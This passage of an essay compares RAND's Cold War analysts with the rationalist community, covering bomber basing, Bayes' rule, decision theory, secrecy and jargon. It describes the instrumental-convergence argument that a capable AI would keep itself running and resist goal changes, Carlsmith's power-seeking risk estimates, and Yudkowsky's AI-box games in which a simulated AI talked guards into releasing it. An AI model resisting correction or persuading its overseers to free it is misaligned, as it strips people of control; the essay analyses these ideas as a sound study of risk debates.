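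The B-47, which made up most of the bomber force, could attack targets up to about 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, but those in the Soviet industrial heartland lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from American bases. The Air Force had therefore planned to send nearly all its combat-ready B-47s overseas once a war began, which would bring them close to their targets but also within easy reach of Soviet bombers. Wohlstetter and his colleagues worked out how costs and losses varied with four distances: from a base to its targets, to good entry points into Soviet defences, to its supplies, and to the enemy's own bases. They then compared four systems that used the same bombers.

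| Wartime system | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Operate from advanced bases overseas | Short flights, but losses and costs rose steeply if the Soviets used more bombs |
| Operate from overseas bases farther back | Longer flights and almost as much danger; the worst of the four |
| Operate from the United States and refuel in the air | Safer bombers, but a ruinous bill for tankers |
| Operate from the United States and refuel on the ground overseas | The cheapest way to destroy the same targets |

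Refuelling in the air was expensive because each extra stretch of range required more tankers, which also needed fuel. A B-47 system cost three times as much at 3,600 miles as at its ordinary range, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. Adding a refuelling base overseas raised the three-year cost of buying and running a wing of B-47s by only about 15 per cent. An air-refuelled force able to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost more than three times as much as a ground-refuelled force that could do the same.

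The study became famous for its estimates of how many bombers would be lost on the ground. Wohlstetter and his colleagues calculated that a surprise attack in 1956 with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers at bases in the United States. With enough warning to fly the planes away, the loss would fall below 20 per cent. Most overseas bases could not expect that much warning, since five-sixths of them were within a hundred miles of the sea. A bomber that used a base near enemy territory only to refuel would be on the ground there for two or three hours, and the Soviets would have to guess when.

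The summary has no payoff table, which supports Wohlstetter's later denial that he had used game theory. But the team did assume an intelligent opponent, as game theorists do. In their analysis, they moved the Soviet fighters to counter each American system, and they recommended feints and random patterns of base use.

The study's effect on policy is harder to measure than its fame suggests. By the time R-266 appeared, the Air Force had already adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers, and Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that its plans were moving even closer to their own. They attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile, but RAND had been briefing the Air Staff and the commands on the findings, so the study probably deserves some of the credit. Its recommendations also required much less change from the Air Force than those of the bomber study. Pilots could keep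 their jets, and the preferred system needed roughly the number of bombers already on order and slightly fewer tankers, at sites the Air Force had already chosen.

### Updating a belief, and counting lives

Rationalist arithmetic is usually much shorter. Suppose you think a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and then find evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds by ten. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 per cent, so the claim is still probably false despite the strong evidence.

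Most people do badly on problems involving Bayes' rule when they rely on intuition. Yudkowsky's introductory essay on the rule uses a medical example in which 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false positive for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer. The physician David Eddy reported in 1982 that most doctors who tried a similar question put the chance at about 75 per cent.

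Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, gives people a reason to act on such probabilities. If a research programme cuts the chance that all eight billion people die by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The programme will almost certainly make no difference, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, so nobody will ever be able to identify 8,000 people it saved. Someone who accepts the calculation can compare such a programme with a hospital or a malaria charity, which explains much of why a small group of people came to care so much about a danger that most others thought remote.

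### Cooperating with a copy

Flood and Dresher hoped that someone would resolve the prisoner's dilemma with a better theory. Nash's comments help explain why people cooperate when they will meet again, but they don't change the bleak result for a single meeting. Some rationalists think they can improve on that result in certain cases.

They started from an argument that philosophers already knew. If the other player is an exact copy of you and will do whatever you do, the only possible results in the first table are $2 each and $1 each, so you should cooperate. The argument can also work for an imperfect copy. If the other player has a chance *q* of making the same choice as you, cooperating earns you 2*q* dollars on average and defecting earns you *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is worth more when *q* exceeds three-quarters. This method, which treats your own choice as evidence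 about what the other player will do, is called evidential decision theory.

Causal decision theorists reply that your choice has no effect on the copy. Whatever it does, you will be a dollar better off if you defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this closely resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he expected you to leave behind a visible thousand. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, yet people who take one box tend to leave much richer.

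In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published a third answer, called functional decision theory. It developed from earlier proposals by Yudkowsky and by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor. In their view, you should treat your decision as the output of a procedure and choose the output that gives the best results wherever that procedure is running. An exact copy runs the same procedure, so both of you cooperate. If another player merely tends to resemble you for some unrelated reason, you should defect. (An evidential theorist might cooperate with both.)

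Six authors, including Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had already taken a different approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They imagined players that are computer programs able to read each other's code. One of their programs cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem implies that each can find the proof. This holds even if different people wrote the programs in different ways. The programs defect against an opponent that always defects, so it cannot exploit them.

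The mathematics in that paper is sound, but philosophers still disagree about whether to cooperate with a copy of oneself. A causal theorist can say that anyone who does so gives up a dollar, and Yudkowsky can answer that his kind of agent gets $2 while the causal theorist's kind gets $1. Both are right, and they disagree over which fact matters when judging a decision. These replies would have been little use to RAND. Alchian and Williams were not copies of each other, and neither government in the Cold War could inspect the other's decision-making the way one program can read another's source code. The theory fits artificial agents much better than generals, because people can duplicate and inspect artificial agents.

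### The shared inheritance

Both groups took their idea of a rational chooser largely from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Besides the theory of games, the book contains a theory of how one person should choose between risks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet a few conditions of consistency, such as not going in circles, every outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

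Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, gives the example of a traveller who must choose between a certain trip to Singapore and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. Suppose that she likes London best and Cairo least, and values the lottery and Singapore equally. If London has a utility of 1 and Cairo 0, Singapore must have a utility of 0.2. Game theorists need such numbers for their payoff tables, as does anyone who calculates an expected value.

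Von Neumann and Morgenstern mostly took probabilities as given, which works for roulette but helps little with a kind of war or machine that nobody has seen. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Bayesian reasoning about unprecedented events therefore had a mathematical foundation before Yudkowsky was born. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science lists Bayesian decision theory beside game theory, systems analysis and nuclear strategy in its description of Cold War thought.

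RAND had trouble defining utilities. In 1948 it asked Kenneth Arrow, a 27-year-old summer intern, to write down a utility function for the Soviet Union. Arrow went on to publish a famous proof that countries may not have one. Snow gives an example with three voters. Alice ranks cold war first, disarmament second and hot war third. Bob ranks disarmament first, hot war second and cold war third. Charlie ranks hot war first, cold war second and disarmament third. Two of the three prefer cold war to disarmament, two prefer disarmament to hot war, and two prefer hot war to cold war, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's are consistent. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can always avoid such cycles if it also meets a few conditions that seem mild and fair.

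### Rules and judgment

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), the historian Paul Erickson and five co-authors call this style of thought "Cold War rationality" and describe it as formal, algorithmic and mechanical. Earlier philosophers had thought of reason as including judgment, the ability to see which rule suits a case and when to set it aside. Erickson and his co-authors argue that after 1945 many American social scientists looked for rules that a machine could follow and that would give the same answer whoever applied them. In a passage that Amadae quotes, they say such rules were attractive because they avoided the "messes" that arise when decision makers have personalities, histories and prejudices. The appeal is easy to understand given that nuclear weapons were involved.

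Amadae goes further and argues that game theory, by removing understanding from the definition of rationality, helped make it respectable to prepare to fight and win a nuclear war. The thesis about rules seems right about game theory's ambitions but fits RAND's daily work less well. Wohlstetter's team had no algorithm for deciding which distances mattered, which Soviet responses to consider or when to distrust their own figures. Amadae also notes that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s because it had failed to produce a science of war.

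Experiments on how people actually choose also weakened the rules, and they began early. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people gambles for real money, worked out a utility curve for each person, and used it to predict later choices. By Roth's account, they found the predictions roughly right in direction but less accurate than they had hoped. The French economist Maurice Allais found a more serious problem, which he published in 1953. He asked people to choose between these two options:

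- 100 million francs for certain
- a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

Then he offered them another pair:

- an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing
- a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing

Many people took the certain 100 million in the first pair and the chance of 500 million in the second. No one who maximises expected utility can make both choices. If each option is a set of a hundred tickets, 89 of them pay 100 million under either option in the first pair and nothing under either option in the second. Those 89 tickets can't affect the decision, and the other 11 offer the same choice in both pairs.

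Allais thought that experiments like this could help define rational behaviour as well as test theories of it. If sensible people kept breaking the rule, perhaps the rule was wrong. Savage had himself given the forbidden pair of answers when Allais questioned him, but after thinking it over he decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer. Yudkowsky took Savage's side in a 2008 essay, arguing that a person with such preferences could be led to pay to switch one way and then pay again to switch back.

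In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned human error into a large field of research. They found, for instance, that people deciding whether a case belongs to a category neglect how common that category is, as Eddy's doctors did. Such findings were awkward for the heirs of Cold War rationality, who wanted to predict what other people would do as well as advise their own side. A theory of deterrence that assumes consistent opponents is unreliable if they are inconsistent. Psychology was only one cause of the decline. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science emphasises politics, noting that détente made nuclear war seem less imminent and that defeat in Vietnam discredited the "action intellectuals" who had promised victory through analysis.

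Yudkowsky drew heavily on Kahneman and Tversky's experiments in his early essays, many of which he wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He used the theory of expected utility as a standard that people fail to meet rather than as a description of how they behave, so each new failure gave him another thing to practise. In 2012 members of the rationalist community founded the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley, which ran workshops where people tried to notice their own errors and form better habits. The center hoped to improve people's own reasoning, whereas RAND's analysts had hoped to give officials better calculations.

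It is much harder to show that this works than to show that people make mistakes. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2007 that learning about biases can make clever people reason worse, because they gain new ways to dismiss arguments they dislike and rarely apply them to their own arguments.

### Assumptions in the inputs

Critics of both groups have objected that formal methods hide the important assumptions in the inputs. The bomber study is a clear example, since anyone could have checked the arithmetic without noticing that it assigned no cost to the crews. The base study had a less obvious gap. Wohlstetter and his colleagues calculated what a Soviet attack would destroy, but their comparison assumed a war and included no estimate of how likely it was.

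RAND's analysts handled some of the uncertainty in their inputs well, by stating the inputs and varying them. Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviets would be able to do in 1956, so they compared basing options under an attack with 30 bombs and another with 120. Advanced overseas bases cost less than air refuelling in the first case and about the same in the second. Ground refuelling was cheapest in both, so its lead did not depend on guessing the number of bombs correctly. The test could only cover assumptions that the team had thought to vary.

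They could also point out that relying on intuition was worse. In *Analysis for Military Decisions*, a set of lectures for officials, Quade argued that choosing between weapons involves too many fields for anyone to be an expert in all of them. A general who relies on intuition also makes assumptions, but no one else can inspect them. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* sets a modest standard, under which an analysis is helpful if it finds a better system than people would otherwise have accepted.

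But someone has to be able to tell which system is better. Snow argues that the bomber study failed because pilots could contradict it, and that RAND's analysts then moved to nuclear war, where no one could contradict them. He overstates this, since the Air Force knew how far a B-47 could fly and what a tanker cost, but he is right about a Soviet attack, because nobody had seen one.

The problem is more acute for the rationalists, because their most important inputs are often not based on any measurements. Suppose the research programme that saves 8,000 lives in expectation costs $10 million, or $1,250 a life. That is well below the several thousand dollars a life that charity evaluators estimate for the best malaria programmes. But if the programme cuts the risk by one in a billion instead of one in a million, the cost rises to $1.25 million a life, and the money should go to mosquito nets.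 A donor cannot determine by experiment which estimate of the risk reduction is right, and a research programme might even increase the risk.

Daniel Ellsberg raised a related difficulty in 1961, while he was at RAND. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think there are fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think there are more than 30 black balls. Ellsberg thought it was reasonable to dislike betting on unknown odds, and no single probability could express that dislike. Bayesians reply that you still have to choose, and that your choice will imply a probability even if you refuse to name one.

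Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, defended invented numbers in 2013 because writing them down can reveal that an intuitive conclusion makes no sense. Writing them down also gives opponents something definite to attack, and in this respect the rationalists' short calculations are easier to criticise than R-266. Yudkowsky has been more cautious, arguing that a number made up from a vague feeling may be worse than the feeling. He also invented "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an absurdly large number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat is, the mugger can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Yudkowsky did not think he had a satisfactory solution. He has said that his own fear of AI does not depend on tiny probabilities, because he considers disaster likely. This avoids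 the mugging problem, but his argument then depends on how he judged that probability.

Bayes' rule has its own weakness in a close community, where opinions that seem independent may share a source. Three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, would raise the claim's probability from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. But if the evidence is the opinions of three trusted friends who all got their view from the same essay, it counts as only one piece and should raise the probability to about 9 per cent.

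## Secret information, long arguments and specialist language

When people did not share their fears, RAND's analysts would reply that the doubters had not seen the intelligence, while the rationalists usually replied that they had not read the argument. Both replies were often true. Anyone with enough time can read the rationalists' arguments on LessWrong, but RAND's intelligence was secret, and members of the public could not get past its lobby.

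### Clearances and the need to know

The American government classified documents as confidential, secret or top secret. A clearance let someone see material up to a certain level, but only if his work required it, a condition known as "need to know". Above top secret came special clearances, each for a particular source or subject and often with its own code word. The New York Review of Books explains, for example, that an official needed clearances called Talent and Keyhole to see American satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. The existence of many special clearances was itself secret. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* quotes Ellsberg as saying, "There is no one person who even knows what all the clearances are," and describes how clearances determined a person's status.

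RAND built its offices around these rules. According to American Heritage, it had a guard in the lobby, doors that opened only for people with a special pass, a top-secret section in the library, and a basement room for people with special clearances, where analysts played war games. RAND also kept a register of top-secret documents. These controls had gaps. Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo* reprints testimony from Ellsberg's 1973 trial, including a form he signed in March 1969, promising to keep five documents in his custody and not to copy any part of them. A witness also agreed that eighteen of the trial exhibits were apparently never entered in the register, contrary to RAND's security manual.

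Hixson (2011), reviewing an article by the historian Janet Farrell Brodie on secrecy in RAND's early years, says it shows that secrecy was part of RAND's mission from the start, and at an unprecedented level. The Manhattan Project had been at least as secret, so the novelty was probably that a private organisation kept this level of secrecy permanently rather than for the length of a war.

Ellsberg said in an interview carried by KMUW (2017) that most of what he read in his long first summer at RAND was only "secret". But the documents that frightened him were top secret. He recalls in *Secrets*, his memoir of the Vietnam years, that he arrived just as intelligence estimates were predicting that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. RAND's own top-secret studies had already concluded that a surprise attack might leave American bombers unable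 to retaliate. Together, the estimates and studies implied that the Soviets might soon be able to disarm the United States.

An analyst who believed those documents had little reason to be reassured by calm outsiders, who had not read them. But the fear was more common outside RAND than it seemed to the analysts. By 1960 newspapers were covering the "missile gap" heavily, and John F. Kennedy was campaigning on it. RAND's analysts differed from worried newspaper readers mainly in having seen figures and official estimates, which made them more confident.

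Sometimes people with clearances did learn of a danger that outsiders could not have known about. While studying how commanders in the Pacific would receive an order to launch nuclear weapons, Ellsberg learned that President Eisenhower had secretly authorised some of them to attack on their own if they lost contact with Washington, which at the time happened almost daily. Some had passed the authority to subordinates. When Ellsberg briefed Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, early in 1961, Bundy had been in office for nearly a month and did not know.

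### What a cleared analyst could say

An analyst could share his reasoning with the public more easily than his evidence. In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter published "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in *Foreign Affairs*. It gave readers the general argument of his classified work on vulnerable bombers. They could check the logic but not the intelligence on Soviet forces that made the problem seem so pressing.

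Analysts also had to mislead people. Ellsberg argues in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* that a promise to keep a secret amounts to a promise to lie when someone gets close to it. When his friend Tony Russo, a RAND colleague with a top-secret clearance, asked whether he knew anyone with access to a certain study of Vietnam, Ellsberg said no. He had worked on the study, later known as the Pentagon Papers, and it was in his office safe. After years of practice, he found the lie easy. In his view, people kept such promises partly out of pride that an elite group had trusted them and partly out of fear for their careers.

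The secrecy rules often kept information from colleagues rather than from the Soviet Union. In August 1964 Ellsberg left RAND for a job at the Pentagon under John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense. A couple of weeks later he spoke by telephone with Michael Forrestal, who coordinated Vietnam policy between departments, and quoted a cable from the ambassador in Saigon. Forrestal had never heard of the series it belonged to. Within hours McNaughton told Ellsberg that he had orders to fire him. Ellsberg kept his job, but McNaughton no longer received his own copies of the cables and had to read them on a clipboard in the defense secretary's office.

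Only a handful of RAND's analysts had clearance for the satellite programme, Ellsberg says in Truthdig's *Daniel Ellsberg*. He was not one of them, but in September 1961 someone at the Pentagon broke the rules and told him the photographs showed that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, not the hundred or more in the official estimate. He could not tell his friends at RAND, because they would all have lost their access if the news had spread. Yet they had already heard something close to the truth. The Army and Navy had been estimating that the Soviets had "a few" missiles, and Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues had called this estimate treasonous. Eisenhower had also doubted the missile gap, and they had blamed his doubts on old age and golf.

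By late 1968 Ellsberg had concluded that clearances could make people stupid. Henry Kissinger was about to become Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Ellsberg warned him what would happen when he received fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the speech as Ellsberg later reconstructed it. Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written for years without the secret information. Within weeks he would forget that he had ever lacked it and think everyone else a fool. After that, he would stop learning from people without the clearances, because he would wonder only what they would say if they knew the secrets.

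Ellsberg had given Kissinger more practical advice in Saigon in 1965, telling him to skip the official briefings and talk to people who spoke Vietnamese and knew the countryside, without their bosses in the room. Kissinger did so, and Ellsberg thought he learned a lot in a couple of short visits. Those people had learned what they knew by living there, and Ellsberg later feared that Kissinger would ignore this kind of knowledge.

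Other advisers believed their clearances made their advice worth having. In a memo to Kissinger, *Francis Bator Writes on Security Clearances*, Davis (1971) summarised a letter from Bator, a Harvard professor. Ellsberg had just leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Bator pleaded with the White House not to react by restricting the clearances of "the right set of outsiders", in which he included himself.

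### A public argument that takes months to read

The rationalists started with almost no secret information, but newcomers faced a very large amount of reading. The 2015 edition of Yudkowsky's early essays contains more than three hundred of them, and for years LessWrong regulars told newcomers who raised a familiar objection to "read the Sequences", as they called the collection.

Roughly, the rationalists argue that an extremely capable machine could have almost any goal, because intelligence does not make it kind. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal, since these would all help it succeed. This idea is called instrumental convergence. They also argue that engineers do not know how to give a machine exactly the goals they want, or how to check that they have done so. A machine with slightly wrong goals could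 therefore come into conflict with people, and would win if it were capable enough. Every step has drawn objections, replies and further replies, and few people with another job have time to follow them all.

The length has one great advantage over secrecy, which is that a determined critic can take the argument apart. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, broke it into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

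| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones with acceptable goals than ones that are merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some will seek power over people in harmful ways | 65% |
| They will end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
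| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these numbers give about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. A reader who accepts every number except the third, and would put that at 10 per cent, gets a little over 1 per cent. Nobody outside the government could have reworked RAND's count of Soviet missiles in this way.

But some rationalists have suggested that reading is not enough. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of more than forty reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Near the end he wrote that understanding and accepting the list would not make a reader ready to do important work on the problem. He said the ability that mattered was being able to write the list unprompted, which apparently nobody else had done. This is a claim to special knowledge that outsiders cannot gain by studying, and it makes Yudkowsky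 the main judge of who has the ability, though he may be right that original thinkers are rare.

### Do sceptics know the argument?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field tested how familiar AI experts were with such ideas. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Of his 111 respondents, 66 per cent were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent (about ten people) were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey.

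In Field's survey, 63 per cent of respondents said they had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Only 33 per cent were unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Field's abstract gives the 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all, which understates what his respondents knew.

People who knew less about these ideas tended to worry less. Field asked about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

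Another explanation is that few people outside the group that worries about AI use its vocabulary. People who already worry read about the subject and so learn its terms. Sceptics' unfamiliarity with those terms therefore doesn't show that they are sceptical because they have read too little. Field's respondents also had gaps in ordinary machine learning. Some 41 per cent were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard textbook topic, and the safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about such topics.

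Just over half of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 63 per cent were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". At least 14 per cent must therefore have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

Field's figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. He also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, either one of three warnings about AI or other technologies or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. However, five minutes' reading is a weak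 test, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. The response rate was also low, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer. If so, instrumental convergence was even less well known among experts in general than the 63 per cent suggests.

### Secrets among the rationalists

Rationalists have always made some exceptions to openness. In 2002 Yudkowsky wanted to show that people could not keep a dangerous AI safe simply by confining it to a computer and talking to it through a screen. He played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who had resolved not to let it out. The first two let him out, and he eventually won three of five games. He has never published how he won, which is odd in a community that values explicit argument so highly. Everyone else has to rely on the players' word that the results were genuine.

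Nick Bostrom introduced a more formal idea in 2011, the information hazard, which he defined as a risk that arises when true information spreads. A recipe for a dangerous virus is an obvious example. LessWrong's most famous case began in 2010, when a member called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. He later said that he had not believed the argument but thought it wrong to spread something that might be harmful to read. The ban made the idea much better known.

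MIRI went further in November 2018, when Nate Soares, then its director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI feared that a discovery about how minds work might help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Soares also wanted his researchers to be able to follow an idea without worrying at each step whether it would be safe to publish.

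Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, later wrote that secrecy had already been spreading there. She recalled that staff were not supposed to ask one another about their projects, in case somebody had to reveal that he was working on a secret one. This resembled RAND's need-to-know rule, although MIRI had no investigators, no legal penalties and only a few dozen people. At the end of 2020 Soares announced that the research the policy had protected had largely failed. Outsiders had been unable to judge whether it was promising or why it failed.

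MIRI's reasoning is sound if its researchers were likely to discover something dangerous. If they weren't, the policy deprived them of outside criticism without any benefit. Outsiders could not easily tell which was true, because the evidence was in the unpublished work.

Secrecy at AI companies now matters far more than secrecy at MIRI. Some rationalists, and many people who came to AI safety through LessWrong or effective altruism, work at these companies. They see models that the public cannot use, and they sign agreements not to talk about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote on LessWrong before he joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists reported it, but former employees still had to protect its confidential information.

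If an employee tested an unreleased model and concluded that his company could not safely release it, he would be in much the same position as RAND's analysts in 1958. He might well know of a danger that outsiders could not see, but he could not show them the evidence. A rationalist in that position could no longer tell sceptics that everything they need is on the internet, even if the company was keeping secrets from its competitors rather than trying to hide the danger.

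### Learning to talk about nuclear war

Specialist language can also keep outsiders at a distance, even when nothing is secret. The best-known account is *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987). In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn was one of forty-eight college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, taught by civilian strategists. She then spent a year at the university centre that had run it, going to lectures, interviewing students and arguing with the staff. The strategists used ideas that RAND had done much to develop, although the centre was not RAND and RAND's most famous years were long past.

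Cohn was appalled by the language and charmed by the men, whom she found funny, intelligent and decent. Here are some of the terms she heard:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clean bomb | A bomb that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation |
| Countervalue attack | The destruction of cities |
| Collateral damage | Dead people |
| Reentry vehicle, or RV | A nuclear warhead |
| Footprint | The pattern in which one missile's warheads land |
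| Fratricide | One warhead destroying another from the same side |

Defence specialists also used a great deal of sexual imagery. A lecturer on disarmament said solemnly that "to disarm is to get rid of all your stuff", and an officer on a submarine invited visitors to put a hand through a hole and pat a missile. Cohn did not think that such talk revealed the speakers' private motives, since they had inherited much of it. Herman Kahn had made similar jokes decades earlier. He told Air Force officers that they had a "wargasm" instead of a war plan, as a criticism of their intention to fire everything at once.

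Cohn then learned the language and found it fun. The acronyms were quick and racy, and using them made her feel that she belonged and that the weapons were under control. She became less frightened of nuclear war and could talk about it for days without thinking of the people it would burn.

She also tried asking her questions in plain English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple, however well informed the questions were. When she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance", they talked to her at length, but she found it hard to say what she had wanted to say. She could not use the word "peace" without sounding like a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which referred to the numbers and types of weapons on each side.

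In one of Cohn's examples, a columnist described a future in which each missile carried a single warhead and it took about two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. If each side had 1,000 missiles and one side fired them all at the other's silos, it would destroy 500 and have none left, while its victim would still have 500. The columnist concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed", which makes sense only if you count missiles and leave out people. Cohn pointed out that about a thousand nuclear bombs would just have exploded in the victim's country and none in the aggressor's.

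Her criticism of the sentence is fair, but people could also use the calculation to help prevent a war. If each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five of the other side's, and in a crisis both sides would be tempted to fire first. The columnist's imagined future had banned such missiles. The arithmetic was a reason for the ban, and it would probably have persuaded a general more than a description of burned bodies would.

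Defenders of technical language usually say that it saves time and helps people think calmly about frightening things. Cohn accepted that acronyms make speech and writing faster. Kahn, whom critics accused of icy rationality, had asked them in 1962, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" Surgeons also talk about patients in ways that would upset the patients' families, and most people want a surgeon to stay calm during an operation. But a surgeon can see the patient and soon finds out whether the patient has recovered, whereas a nuclear strategist has only a model and may never notice what it leaves out. Newer members of the strategists' world told Cohn that after a while you stop hearing the words and realise that language isn't the problem. They may have got over a superficial shock, or they may have been showing the very effect she was describing.

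Colleen Larkin had a similar experience a generation later. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) recalls reading Cohn as a student at Wellesley, a women's college, and taking the strategists' vocabulary as a challenge. She mastered it and became a scholar of nuclear strategy, then caught herself getting impatient with outsiders who fell silent when the jargon started. She thinks Cohn was right about the language's appeal, but she is less critical of the people who use it. She argues that every field has its own terms, that some emotional distance is probably necessary, and that the great majority of people who work on nuclear weapons want to avoid a war. The closest she has seen them come to a fistfight was over the morality of killing civilians in a "limited" nuclear exchange, so the jargon had evidently not stopped them from thinking about moral questions.

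Larkin leaves open whether such language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. Cohn's study could not settle that, because she was one observer at one centre, was already horrified by nuclear weapons when she arrived, and drew much of her best evidence from changes in her own mind. Her claim that the language could not express certain thoughts is too strong, because she and her colleagues could still speak ordinary English. But she showed convincingly that people who did so lost the experts' respect.

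### "What's your p(doom)?"

Rationalists have plenty of their own jargon. An existential risk is an "x-risk", a harmful fact is an "infohazard", and people "update" when they change their minds. The term best known to outsiders is "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It began partly as a joke, and people now share their estimates in interviews and at parties. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the figure at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at practically zero.

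The term p(doom) lets two people compare their views in seconds, but it can also make them seem to agree more than they do. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will build a superhuman AI, and a 40 per cent chance of disaster if so. Another is certain that someone will build it and puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent. Both have a p(doom) of 20 per cent, but they disagree about how likely the technology is and how dangerous it would be. They may also mean different things by doom, since some people count only human extinction while others include a permanent loss of control to machines.

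P(doom) resembles the language of Cohn's strategists in its playful tone and in what the number leaves out, although "doom", unlike "collateral damage", is hardly a euphemism. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing danger was evil corporations using AI unethically, not evil AI destroying humanity. A conversation that starts with p(doom) has no obvious place for that opinion, and someone who insists on it may seem to have missed the point, much as Cohn seemed to when she talked about peace.

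That comparison is plausible, but there seems to be no study that follows newcomers as they learn the rationalists' vocabulary and records which questions they stop asking. A researcher could do one fairly easily by interviewing people before and after a fellowship that trains beginners in AI safety. The little evidence there is points away from the numbing effect that Cohn described. She grew less afraid as she learned the strategists' terms, whereas the experts in Field's survey who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned than the others. But Field asked people for their opinions only once, and someone can rate a danger as very serious without feeling much about it.

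Rationalists also have a technique for avoiding their own jargon. In 2008 Yudkowsky advised people who were stuck in an argument to ban the disputed word and describe what they meant without it. Someone asked for his p(doom) could say what he expects to happen, to whom and by when. Cohn tried roughly this with the strategists, and they thought less of her for it. Whether LessWrong users would respond better probably depends on who is asking.

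## War games, scenarios and forecasts

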